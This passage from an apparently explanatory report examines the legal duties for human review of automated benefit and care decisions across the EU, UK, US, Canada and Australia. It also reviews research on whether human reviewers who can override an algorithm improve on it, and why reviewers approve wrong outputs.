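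The Act doesn't require a person to reconsider every case. Its rule that two people must separately verify a result covers certain identifications of people from biometric data, not benefit decisions. An agency could therefore have qualified people monitoring the system as a whole while most decisions went out unchecked. Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply to those decisions.

None of these oversight duties applies yet to benefit systems. They were due to start in August 2026, but in July *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act. The new date for high-risk uses of this kind is 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

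The Act also excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, because its definition of AI requires a system to infer how to produce its output. The Act would therefore not cover a pure points table. A funding formula whose weights come from fitting data is harder to classify. This is an odd distinction, because the technique matters little to the older person.

### A qualified person before a refusal

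US law has no general counterpart to Article 22. It regulates particular programs, and its health insurance rules mainly address refusals of coverage. Since January 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage plans to base decisions about medical necessity on each patient's history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. CMS told plans in February 2024 that they may use software to help predict how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, but cannot end coverage on that prediction alone.

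If the plan expects to refuse care as medically unnecessary, a physician or other suitable health professional must review the case first. The reviewer needs a current licence, expertise appropriate to the service and knowledge of Medicare's coverage criteria. If the patient appeals a refusal based on medical necessity, a physician who took no part in the original decision must review it.

These rules set strong requirements for involving a human reviewer and for that reviewer's competence. They are less explicit about the reviewer's authority. A professional must review the first refusal, but the rules don't state that the plan must follow that professional's opinion. They also don't cover how a plan sets its reviewers' targets. The members suing UnitedHealth and Humana have had to argue mainly from their contracts. CMS proposed further rules on AI in Medicare Advantage in November 2024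 but left them out of the final rule in April 2025.

California went further with SB 1120, in force since January 2025. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may determine medical necessity. An insurer's AI tool must not "deny, delay, or modify" care on that ground, and must not rely solely on data about groups of patients. The ban on delay matters because patients can go without treatment even when nobody has refused it, as happened in the WISeR backlogs. A tool may still approve care quickly, so the law requires a human decision where a mistake would leave a patient without treatment.

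Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to review each denial based on medical necessity individually, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. This describes the reviewer's job better than a rule requiring only a signature would, though it would be hard to prove what a doctor relied on.

The strictest state rules largely don't apply to Medicare Advantage plans, which cover many people over 65, because federal law overrides most state regulation of these plans, apart from rules on licensing and solvency. SB 1120 is more useful to people with other insurance that California regulates.

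The main protection in state home care programs such as Arkansas's is a hearing. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer a hearing with an impartial official before it stops welfare payments, and Medicaid's rules follow that decision. The older person usually has to request the hearing. The official can correct a decision that misapplies the state's rules, but generally cannot replace a valid formula with a more generous one.

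### More involvement when the stakes are higher

Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board first issued in 2019, sets different requirements for different systems. It covers software that makes an administrative decision or a related assessment about a client, so it still applies when an official makes the final decision. The agency answers a long questionnaire about the system, and the score determines which of four impact levels the system falls under.

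| Impact level | Likely effects | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; brief and reversible | None required in the individual decision |
| II | Moderate; short-term and likely reversible | None required in the individual decision |
| III | High; lasting and difficult to reverse | Human takes part at defined points and makes the final decision |
| IV | Very high; permanent and irreversible | Human takes part at defined points and makes the final decision |

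Varying the duty of human review this way leaves staff more time for decisions that can do serious harm. But an error that seems short-term to an agency may last for much of a very ill person's remaining life. An agency would require too little review if it judged reversibility by whether it could correct its records.

The directive's reach is limited too. It binds federal departments, so it can affect federal pensions, but the provinces run most home care.

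### When software removes a discretion

Australian courts have sometimes looked for human reasoning behind a decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a majority of the Full Federal Court held that a computer-generated letter about a tax debt was not a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. Parliament can avoid this problem by authorising computers to make decisions. Social security law does this by treating the program's decision as the department head's own, and the Aged Care Act 2024 also allows computer programs to make certain decisions. This authority settles whose decision it is in law but doesn't give anyone the power to depart from the formula.

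The opposite problem arises when the law gives staff a power that the software doesn't let them use. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) investigated a system that penalises job seekers who miss appointments or fail to search for work. Most of them were of working age, so the case is evidence of how agencies automate the law, not of what older people need.

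Before April 2022, an official who found that a job seeker had persistently failed to meet these obligations without a reasonable excuse had to reduce or cancel the person's payment. Parliament then changed "must" to "may" in the law, so an official who rejected the excuse also had to consider whether the penalty was appropriate in the person's circumstances. For example, the person might have missed a morning appointment but turned up that afternoon.

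Nobody changed the software, so when an official recorded a failure without a reasonable excuse, the system cancelled the payment at once and the official could not decide against it. Officials did not consider whether to cancel, either. The department paused these cancellations in July 2024, after 964 people had lost payments. Another 45 people then lost theirs automatically under a related provision, bringing the total to the figure in Information Age's *Not lawful govt system cancelled 1,009 job seekers' benefits*.

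A human took part in these cases and had legal authority, but this made no difference because recording one finding triggered the whole result. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found the cancellations unlawful and criticised the lack of consultation and the quality checks that had missed the error. The employment department had told him that it had not changed its procedures because the amendment was meant to reflect existing practice. A checker who compared cases with those procedures could therefore have found every case correct.

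In aged care, the mismatch is reversed. The software lets an assessor enter a different funding level, but the department interprets the law as forbidding it. An auditor who wants to know whether a human can change a result therefore has to read the statute and then watch someone try to change one in the software.

The 2022 amendments had also required the department head to make a Digital Protections Framework covering natural justice, human rights, bias, privacy and accessibility. More than three years later, the department had drafted the framework but not made it, because it wanted to stay consistent with the government's response to the royal commission into Robodebt. The Ombudsman thought it should have made the framework anyway and revised it later if necessary. This seems right, because the automatic penalties continued in the meantime.

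The Robodebt royal commission reported in July 2023 and recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in public services. The framework would include the provisions on review, explanation and publication that the Ombudsman later found the aged care department had not followed. The commission regarded "removing the human element" as a key factor in the harm Robodebt caused, but neither the framework nor the auditing body it also proposed would require a human to make each decision.

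The Attorney-General's Department began consulting on a general framework in November 2024 and had not finished the work when the Ombudsman reported in August 2025. A smaller reform takes effect on 10 December 2026, when amendments to the Privacy Act will require organisations to disclose in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions that computer programs make or substantially help to make. This may help an advocate discover that an algorithm exists, but it gives the older person no right to a human reviewer.

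### Does age or vulnerability change the duty?

None of these laws guarantees someone a human decision-maker because they are old. The GDPR's introductory text singles out children as the age group that should not be subject to solely automated decisions of this kind. The ICO explains that a decision with little effect on most people may have a significant effect on someone at risk, and it also uses children as its example. The same reasoning would cover a frail man who loses one weekly visit, if that is when somebody checks his medicines.

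Vulnerability has a more direct effect in Canada, where the impact questionnaire includes a question about whether clients are particularly vulnerable. A yes raises the system's score, which can help move it into the levels that require a human decision. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of high-risk systems will have to consider likely harm to children and, where appropriate, other vulnerable groups. This risk-management duty does not entitle a vulnerable person to an extra review.

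In the UK, the Information Commissioner's Office expects organisations to hear people's objections in a way that suits those people's characteristics and needs. An online form alone is unlikely to be enough for an agency serving people with dementia. Australia's Aged Care Act similarly gives older people a right to an assessment that suits those living with dementia or another cognitive impairment. This right covers how the assessment takes place and doesn't give the assessor power over the funding level.

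### How the laws compare

The table shows the law as of December 2026, except for the AI Act's duties, which start a year later. "Afterwards" means that a person can get human review after the decision is made, usually by asking for it.

| Law | Human review before the decision | Human review afterwards | Can the reviewer override the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, unless an exception applies | Yes, where an exception allows automation | Yes, according to regulators' guidelines |
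| EU: AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (from 2 December 2027) | Oversight of the system, but not of every decision | No separate right under these articles | Yes |
| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Only for some decisions, mainly those using health data without a permitted ground | Yes, if the decision was solely automated | Yes, according to the ICO's draft guidance |
| US: Medicare Advantage rules | Yes, for refusals on medical necessity | Yes, by a different physician on appeal | Implied at first review; yes on appeal |
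| US: California's SB 1120 | Yes, for refusals, delays and changes on medical necessity | Through the insurer's ordinary appeals | Yes, the professional makes the determination |
| US: Medicaid hearings | Yes, on request before existing benefits stop | Yes, on request | Yes, but only within the program's rules |
| Canada: federal directive | Yes at levels III and IV | Through whatever appeal the program offers | Yes at levels III and IV |
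| Australia: job seeker penalties since 2022 | Yes, the person's circumstances need consideration | Yes, on request | Yes, by deciding not to cancel |
| Australia: ongoing home care funding and priority | A delegate approves the assessment | Yes, on request | No, only errors in the inputs can change the result |

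## Do people who can override decide better than the algorithm alone?

Many of these laws call for a reviewer who can change the result. That power helps older people only if reviewers correct more errors than they introduce. To test this, researchers need to compare the decisions people make with an algorithm's help against those the algorithm would have made alone. Comparing people with and without an algorithm isn't enough, because the algorithm alone might do better than either. Almost all the evidence comes from other fields, mainly bail and child protection.

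### Professionals against formulas

Psychologists first studied the simpler question of whether professionals or formulas predict more accurately. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled such studies of human health and behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and did substantially better in 33–47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

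A common explanation is that people are good at collecting information but combine it inconsistently. A nurse may notice an empty fridge and a bruised arm that no form covers, then give them more weight on a quiet day than on a busy one. If so, a person should collect the information and a formula should combine it, which is roughly how the Australian assessment works. But nobody has shown that the Australian formula has this advantage over its assessors. Grove and colleagues' result is also weak evidence about how well professionals decide when they can see the formula's answer and change it.

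### Combining people with AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured how well people alone, AI alone and the two together performed. In more than 95% of the combinations, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

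The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations over the people alone. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own, by 0.54. One of the experiments gave similar participants the same kind of advice on different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
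|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% correct | 69% correct |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% correct | 73% correct | 90% correct |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. Participants knew enough about birds to catch the AI's mistakes, but many who rejected its answer about a hotel review probably replaced a right answer with a wrong one. If the same holds in home care, the value of an override depends on whether assessors or the formula would do better alone, and nobody has measured that.

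Those experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has improved a lot since. In *AutoAnalysis*, published in October 2026, the same researchers analysed 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They used AI agents to find the papers and extract the figures, and made small checks themselves. The pattern was much the same. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. This second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone.

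People and AI did better together when each handled different parts of the task, although the researchers treat this as an idea to test in future experiments, not an established cause. In the 2026 analysis, people also gained more from AI that explained its advice, but explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis.

As AI improves, it will outperform human reviewers at more tasks, and giving a person the final say in those tasks will reduce accuracy. This matters for tools such as the one Nevada planned for drafting benefit rulings, but much less for a points table written into legislation, which doesn't improve when AI does. The 2026 analysis excluded rule-based aids and simple predictive models.

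### Judges who override

American bail judges decide whether to release people awaiting trial, and in many places software gives the judge a risk score. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The algorithm scored defendants on facts such as age and criminal record, then recommended release or detention. The judges rejected 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

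A strict judge will have fewer released defendants who are rearrested or miss court, simply because she releases fewer people. The researchers therefore compared each judge with what the algorithm would have achieved at the same release rate. For example, if a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 16 of those released are rearrested or miss court, the researchers would compare that 16 with the number who would have done so if the algorithm had released the 80 defendants with the lowest scores.

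Some of those 80 were in jail because the judge had detained them, so nobody knows how they would have behaved. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges released many more people than others, so the researchers used this variation to estimate the missing results. If they had instead assumed the best and then the worst about every detained defendant, they could have concluded only that between 0% and 98% of the judges did worse than the algorithm.

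An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. On average, overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, and nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by overriding at random.

The better judges would have been hard to pick out in advance, because they had about as many years of experience as the others and overrode the algorithm about as often for defendants who looked similar on paper. They were, however, less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent offence.

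A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems to favour human judgement, but it covered only one judge, who may have been better than most. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases in which the judge either did or didn't receive a risk score with a recommendation. The judge departed from the recommendation in roughly 30% of cases and made about as many errors with it as without it. Always following the recommendation would have produced more errors than the judge made in predicting missed court dates and violent crime.

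The studies also measured different things. The Dane County recommendations were harsher than the judge's own decisions, and many of their errors were proposals of cash bail for people who would have behaved well without it. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, which removed differences in strictness. This difference matters because an algorithm can rank people well by risk and still recommend detaining too many of them.

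If the Australian home care formula gives everyone too little, assessors could improve on it just by raising people's levels, even if they were no better than the formula at telling who needs the most. In that case the government could get the same benefit by making the formula more generous. Overrides improve on a more generous formula only if assessors pick the right people to move up.

*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of the research on AI and judges, concludes that AI tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Judges who are free to ignore a score may mostly keep deciding as they did before.

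### Child-protection workers and a faulty score

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a predictive model to help hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The model turns government records about the family into a score from 1 to 20. The software marks an investigation as mandatory for the families at highest risk, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip one. After the tool launched in August 2016, staff discovered a fault that had entered zeros for some facts, so workers had seen the wrong score for some families.

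De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores to find out whether incorrect ones had misled workers. Their data covered 11,802 referrals from before and after the launch. Workers investigated 66% of all flagged families, compared with 57% of those flagged by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those who should have had a higher score and around 30% of the rest. The results of investigators' visits supported these choices. Among the visited families in that range, the county accepted for services more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

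This is good evidence that trained staff can catch some of a tool's mistakes, but the effect on mandatory flags was modest. Workers still investigated most of the families flagged by mistake. They also turned down about a third of all flags, including correct ones, so a worker's refusal was only a weak sign that the flag was wrong. The researchers counted a score as wrong if it differed from what the software should have displayed, so some of the wrongly flagged families may have needed a visit anyway.

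*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) has stronger evidence about what happened to the children. In this randomised trial of 4,681 cases, teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For a random selection of families, the teams could look up a score predicting whether the child would enter foster care within two years. They were free to ignore the score, and they investigated the same share of families whether or not they could see it. Yet children in the families whose scores were available had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries.

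The law didn't allow a test of the algorithm alone, so the researchers estimated its results using assumptions that favoured it. For example, if workers had investigated a child whom the algorithm would have skipped, the researchers assumed that skipping the investigation would have done the child no harm. Workers with the tool did about as well as this best case. The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim, that people and the algorithm together would outperform automation. The health results alone don't prove this, because the difference was not statistically significant. But they show no sign that workers' freedom to disagree with the algorithm harmed children. The algorithm alone would also have sent investigators to more Hispanic and low-income families, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm to them.

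The workers' choices improved, especially in complicated cases, although they did not investigate more children with high scores. Notes from their meetings suggest that the tool helped them notice changes in a family's circumstances. Grimon and Mills think the workers may have considered which children an investigation would help, whereas the score only predicted which children were at risk. A high-risk child may gain nothing from another visit if the agency already knows the family well.

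### Why the results differ

The child-protection workers had information that their algorithms did not. In the trial, the score used only past records, while the workers also knew what the caller had just reported. In Allegheny County, workers could open the correct records whatever the score was. The bail judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing. The hearing lasted less than five minutes, and the defendant was usually asked no questions. The report contained facts that the algorithm ignored, but only a few judges used them well.

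An assessor who visits an older person at home is more like the child-protection workers, while an Australian delegate who reads the completed questionnaire, or an American medical director who reads a nursing facility's notes, is more like the judges. The evidence therefore supports overrides by the person who made the visit more than overrides by someone who reads the file afterwards.

The errors also differed. The Allegheny fault made the score conflict with facts on file, so a worker who saw a low score beside a long history of abuse had a specific reason to distrust it, much as in Meehl's broken-leg example. A bail prediction usually goes wrong because nobody can know for certain what a person will do next month, and no document would reveal the mistake.

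Home care involves both kinds of error, but Australian staff can already correct a wrong answer. The dispute in Australia is about cases where accurate answers produce too low a level. The Allegheny study is weak evidence of how well people judge such cases. The trial by Grimon and Mills is more relevant, because its algorithm was working as intended and the workers still improved on it.

Feedback may explain some of the difference, although neither child-protection study nor the large bail study tested this. A bail judge may hear when a defendant she released commits a crime, but she will never learn that someone she detained would have behaved well. That could teach her to be too strict. When a child-protection agency investigates a family, it finds out whether the family needed help, so it can also learn from unnecessary investigations. A home care assessor who meets each person once may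 learn nothing about either kind of mistake unless someone arranges to tell her.

### Studies of older people

None of this research comes from home care assessment. The closest studies of older people don't compare an assessor alone, an algorithm alone and the two together, so direct evidence is missing.

Research on hospital falls, which injure older patients in particular, comes closest to answering this question. Nurses have often filled in a scored checklist to decide which patients need extra precautions. *Interventions to reduce falls in hospitals*, a systematic review, describes two large randomised trials in which hospitals stopped using the score. Jellett and colleagues studied nine hospital units over ten months, and Morris and colleagues studied ten hospitals over three months. Removing the score did not lead to more falls in either trial, and it saved staff time in the nine units.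 Neither trial tested following the score alone, without the nurses' judgment.

Falls are also hard to study because they are uncommon. They happen in fewer than 1% of hospital stays, according to *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment* (2026), so a hospital with 10,000 admissions would have fewer than 100 falls to show who is at risk.

Researchers are still working out which facts about an older patient indicate the most suitable kind of care after hospital. *Identifying Key Predictors of Appropriate Discharge Destinations for Older Inpatients* (Leinert, Fotteler and colleagues, 2026) reviews the literature on this question. A fair comparison between clinicians and software would first need some agreement on the answer.

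Japan is a better place for research on home care. Its public insurance covers long-term care for everyone aged 65 and over who needs it. According to *Impact of home and community-based services on hospitalisation and institutionalisation*, an algorithm uses a 74-item questionnaire to set a provisional level of care. A local committee of physicians, social workers and other specialists then makes the final decision, with a report from the person's own doctor. *Impact of Longitudinal Changes in Dynamic Lower-Limb Function on Care-Needs Certification* (2026) describes the same two stages, so the arrangement has lasted through later changes to the care levels.

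Every Japanese application has both a computed result and one decided by a committee. Suppose two women have the same computed level, and the committee raises one woman's level because of her doctor's report. If people like her later decline faster than people like the other woman, the committee is noticing something the algorithm misses. Researchers would have to allow for the possibility that the extra care that comes with a higher level slows her decline and hides the difference. Having a committee doesn't by itself show that its changes are improvements.

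### What is the right amount of care?

Researchers could count the bail judges' mistakes because the law gave them a narrow aim and the courts recorded whether released defendants met it. Home care has no equivalent record, so researchers would have to choose a substitute measure of need, and each obvious one has a serious weakness.

| Possible measure of need | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Hours of care that similar people receive | Past budgets and the amount of family help affect these hours |
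| The level an expert panel would choose | Experts disagree, and they may share the same blind spots |
| Later falls, hospital stays or moves to a nursing home | The care itself changes these outcomes, and so does luck |
| The older person's own view | Some people understate their needs, and others may not recognise them |

Japan's algorithm came from a statistical analysis of the time carers spend on people. This time can be measured, but it reflects the care people got, so a man whose family did very little for him would have appeared to need little. *Feasibility and potential value of a local governmental frail check-up program* (2025) points out that Japan's criteria for certifying care needs serve the government's administrative purposes and don't come from established scales of daily functioning.

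Australia's formula is based on experts' estimates, so testing it against similar experts would overstate its accuracy. Testing assessors against experts with the same training would overstate the assessors' accuracy for the same reason. There is still no public evidence that anyone has checked the formula against later outcomes, as Hal Swerissen, an emeritus professor of public health at La Trobe University, pointed out in Aged Care Insite's *New aged care algorithm under investigation by ombudsman*.

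*Method for Assigning Priority Levels in Acute Care (MAPLe-AC) predicts outcomes* (2011) compared an algorithm's rankings of older hospital patients in several countries with what later happened to them. Its developers recommended using the tool to support clinical decisions. A formula that failed this test would be hard to defend, but predicting who will do badly is different from knowing how much care would help.

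People can also disagree about who the care is for. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) describes this conflict in American homelessness services, where official rules often give priority to the most vulnerable household but agencies judge their staff by how many households stay housed. The most vulnerable household may not be the one that would gain most from a scarce place.

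The same thing can happen with home care. Suppose a bedridden man already has a wife who cares for him and a nurse who visits daily. Four more hours of help a week would make him a little more comfortable. A woman who needs less help overall might stay out of a nursing home if she got those hours instead. A formula that ranks people by need would put him first. An assessor who overrode it in her favour would look mistaken if the aim is to help those with the greatest need, but correct if the aim is to help those who would benefit most. A researcher has to decide which aim the program has before calling the override an error.

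Overrides may also depend on factors unrelated to the client. In St. Louis, Pokharel and colleagues found that caseworkers overrode more often on Mondays, early in the financial year and when housing places had just become available. Staffing and intake schedules might explain some of this. But a rise in overrides could just mean that staff have more places to offer, so the number of overrides is a poor measure of whether they are correcting mistakes.

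### Outcomes nobody can observe

Even if everyone agreed on the aim, researchers would still face the problem they had with bail. When an insurer stops paying for a woman's rehabilitation, researchers can see how she does without it but not how she would have done with two more weeks. If she falls at home, she might have fallen even with the extra rehabilitation. If a man gets a higher level of home care and stays well, researchers also can't tell whether he needed it.

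A randomised trial can get round much of this difficulty without refusing anybody care that the normal rules would give them. Ben-Michael and colleagues worked out the method for bail, and it could be adapted to care. Suppose that researchers divide 2,000 applicants at random into two equal groups. In one group the formula decides between a lower and a higher level of care. In the other, assessors may override it. These results are invented:

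| Result after a year | Formula only | Assessors may override |
|---|---|---|
| On the lower level and came to harm | 100 | 70 |
| On the lower level and came to no harm | 700 | 650 |
| On the higher level | 200 | 280 |

Because assignment was random, each group should contain about the same number of people who would come to harm on the lower level. The override group has 30 fewer of them on that level, so about 30 more of them must have received the higher one. By the same reasoning, about 50 more people received the higher level who would have been fine without it. The assessors therefore moved up 80 more people than the formula did, and about 30 of those 80 needed it. The researchers can work this out without knowing which individuals needed the higher level.

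The trial would still have to account for the cost of the extra places, much as the large bail study held release rates fixed. The government could instead loosen the formula's cutoffs until 80 more people qualified for the higher level. If that protected 40 people from harm, it would be a better use of the same places than the override, but if it protected only 10, the assessors would be adding something the formula could not.

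Australia couldn't run this trial under its present law, but its ban on overrides makes a simpler study possible. The department could ask assessors to write down the level they would choose before they see the calculated one. Because assessors can't override the formula, people with the same scores would still get the same level. If people whose assessors wanted a higher level later have more falls and hospital stays than others on the same level with similar scores, the assessors know something the formula leaves out. This wouldn't prove that more care would have prevented the harm, but it would be the first direct evidence on whether assessors' judgement deserves more weight. Writing down the level would add a few seconds to each assessment.

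## Why do reviewers approve wrong outputs, and how can this be prevented and detected?

A reviewer can have full authority to change a wrong result and still approve it. She may trust the software too much, have two minutes for the case, lack the fact that would reveal the mistake, or expect trouble if she disagrees. The remedy depends on the cause, since training her to be sceptical won't help if she has no time to check. Nearly all the evidence comes from hiring, medicine, policing and unemployment services, so it shows how reviewers of older people's care are likely to go wrong but not how often they do.

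### Trusting the output too much

Automation bias affects experts as well as novices. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside an AI's suggested ratings. When the AI suggested the wrong rating, radiologists at every level of experience became significantly less accurate, even though they had the images they needed to judge for themselves.

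Reviewers approve wrong outputs partly because people judge from whatever they see first, which psychologists call anchoring. The Dutch Data Protection Authority warns in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a guide it published for consultation, that a label such as "potential fraudster" will influence the reviewer's judgement. A funding level could have the same effect. A reviewer who opens a file headed "level 4" may ask whether level 4 is defensible, and most files contain enough to defend it. If she had read the same file with no level on it, she might have chosen level 6.

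HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports on an experiment in which 528 people in the United States chose among equally qualified applicants for 16 kinds of job. Without AI, or with neutral AI, they chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates. When the AI's recommendations moderately favoured either group, participants favoured the same group. When the recommendations were severely biased, participants' choices were only slightly less biased.

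People don't necessarily defer to computers more than to other advisers. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Participants who were told that the prediction came from an algorithm found it no more persuasive than those who were told it came from a human expert. A reviewer might therefore be as slow to question a level of care recommended by a senior colleague as one recommended by an algorithm.

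### Accepting results that fit a stereotype

In another experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants followed a prediction of poor performance more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The researchers call this selective adherence.

The researchers then repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants, shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. The civil servants did not show the same pattern. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. If so, awareness can help, but it may fade once the scandal is out of the news.

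A reviewer's own judgement can have a similar effect. *‘Just like I thought’* describes a test in which Dutch police officers used a realistic mock policing system. The officers trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their intuition. Officers like these will reject some faulty advice, but a fair system will do little to correct their prejudices.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals can act as a check on a biased system. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an ordinary AI that discriminated, and others from an AI designed to be fair. Gaudeul and colleagues found that the professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. According to the European Commission,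 their oversight did not prevent discrimination when they used the ordinary AI. EU Policy Lab (2025) reports that the fair AI reduced gender bias without eliminating it, and the professionals' own biases still affected their choices.

A figure of 55% doesn't look like blind trust. In an earlier account of the project, EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that the overseers had "largely ignored AI advice". The AI's influence depends on how often the professionals would have made the same choices without it. More worryingly, they followed fair and unfair advice equally often, although a reviewer who can spot discrimination should reject unfair advice more often. Warning them about automation bias might only have made them reject more of both.

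The same problem could arise in home care if the software gives too little help to two people with identical answers, a woman whose daughter lives nearby and a man whose son does. A reviewer who assumes that daughters look after their parents may raise the man's level of help and approve the woman's. This would correct one error but introduce a difference between the sexes that the software did not have.

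### Two minutes per case

A reviewer who works 480 minutes a day and needs 10 minutes for each case can review 48 a day. If her manager assigns her 240, she has 2 minutes for each, less than half the time Nevada planned to give its benefit referees.

A reviewer with 240 cases to check in an eight-hour day can't make up for the lack of time by concentrating on the suspicious ones. Spending 10 minutes on each of 24 cases takes half her day and leaves just over a minute for each of the other 216. She also has to choose those 24 after a quick look at the output she is supposed to be checking.

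Time pressure also favours approval. If approving takes one click and overriding takes 10 minutes of writing up reasons, each override uses up the time for five other cases. Even a conscientious reviewer will save her overrides for the worst results. The EDPS cites aviation research in which people tended not to look for contradictory information once a computer had offered a solution, a tendency that can get worse when time is short.

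### Not enough to go on

More review time helps only if the file contains something that could reveal the error. The Dutch Data Protection Authority gives the example of an address field that is empty because the person's address is protected, which an algorithm may treat as a warning sign. In a care assessment, a blank under "help from family" could mean that nobody helps or that the assessor didn't ask. A reviewer who sees only a total score can't tell which it means.

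Sending a reviewer all the data can also make a well-informed decision harder. Sometimes the reviewer needs to phone the older person and ask one question, which a two-minute limit makes impossible. The Dutch authority thinks reviewers should be able to do this, although it points out that a request for more information can itself be a burden.

### Poland's job centres

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help each person could apply for. This is one of the clearest field examples of reviewers who could override an algorithm but rarely did, although it did not involve older people in need of care.

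AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* explains that the system used 24 facts, eight collected at registration and the rest in a computer-based interview. Staff had to match each answer to a list of set options, such as the 22 for the main obstacle to returning to work. About 30% of people were put in the group for those facing serious difficulties such as chronic disease, disability or addiction, and in practice local centres had little to offer them. Staff could refuse the group that the computer chose, but according to early statistics they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases.

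This rate comes from early statistics, so it may not hold for all five years. It may also miss some informal disagreement, because staff sometimes adapted decisions to what the unemployed person expected, which they could do by choosing different answers.

Staff approved 99% of the results, but that doesn't mean they were happy with them all. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres said that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% said that the system should change. Some may have found it useless because it told them what they already knew, but such low opinions of the software don't explain why staff approved nearly everything.

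AlgorithmWatch reports that staff mostly lacked time to consider decisions in detail and feared repercussions from supervisors. The EDPS adds that they had too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. According to research cited by the Dutch Data Protection Authority, staff were told in a handbook that the system recorded every change. A trainer warned pilot participants not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it".

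Sztandar-Sztanderska argues in *How Context Matters* (2025) that earlier research concentrated on the mental limitations that lead people to over-rely on software and neglected their working conditions. Her study of the Polish system found that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology all shaped how staff oversaw it. Some of these staff may have had no automation bias. Approving a result they doubted could have been the sensible choice for them, given the possible consequences of disagreeing.

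A reviewer may approve an output even when she thinks it is probably wrong. If she thinks there is a 60% chance that it is wrong, and a mistake either way would be equally bad for the older person, she should override it. But she may expect five times as much trouble for a mistaken override as for a mistaken approval, which she can blame on the software. To protect herself, she would approve the output unless she was more than 83% sure it was wrong.

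### Losing the skill to disagree

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out the irony that a company brings in a machine because it does a job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that the machine is doing it properly. The EDPS connects a similar difficulty to the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, attributing the pilots' inability to respond effectively partly to their reliance on automated systems they did not understand well enough.

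The skill of reviewing funding levels could fade in the same way. Someone who has spent years choosing levels for older people has a sense of what a given amount of money will buy and who will struggle with it. If she then only approves calculated levels, she gets less practice at this, and a colleague who joins later may never have done it. Australian assessors lost this task in November 2025, so most experienced ones can probably still do it. If the government restores the override in several years, many assessors may have to learn the skill from the start. The aviation evidence can't show how quickly the skill would fade in care, since flying a plane by hand in an emergency is a very different task.

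Both regulators recommend that reviewers regularly decide some cases without the software. This takes time, but it keeps reviewers in practice and shows managers whether reviewers can still decide cases on their own.

### Deciding before seeing the output

An obvious remedy for anchoring is to ask reviewers to record their own level before they see the calculated one. They can still change their minds after seeing the software's level. The EDPS says that some radiology departments work in roughly this way and that it can reduce automation bias. Recording the reviewer's level first would also help researchers test the Australian formula.

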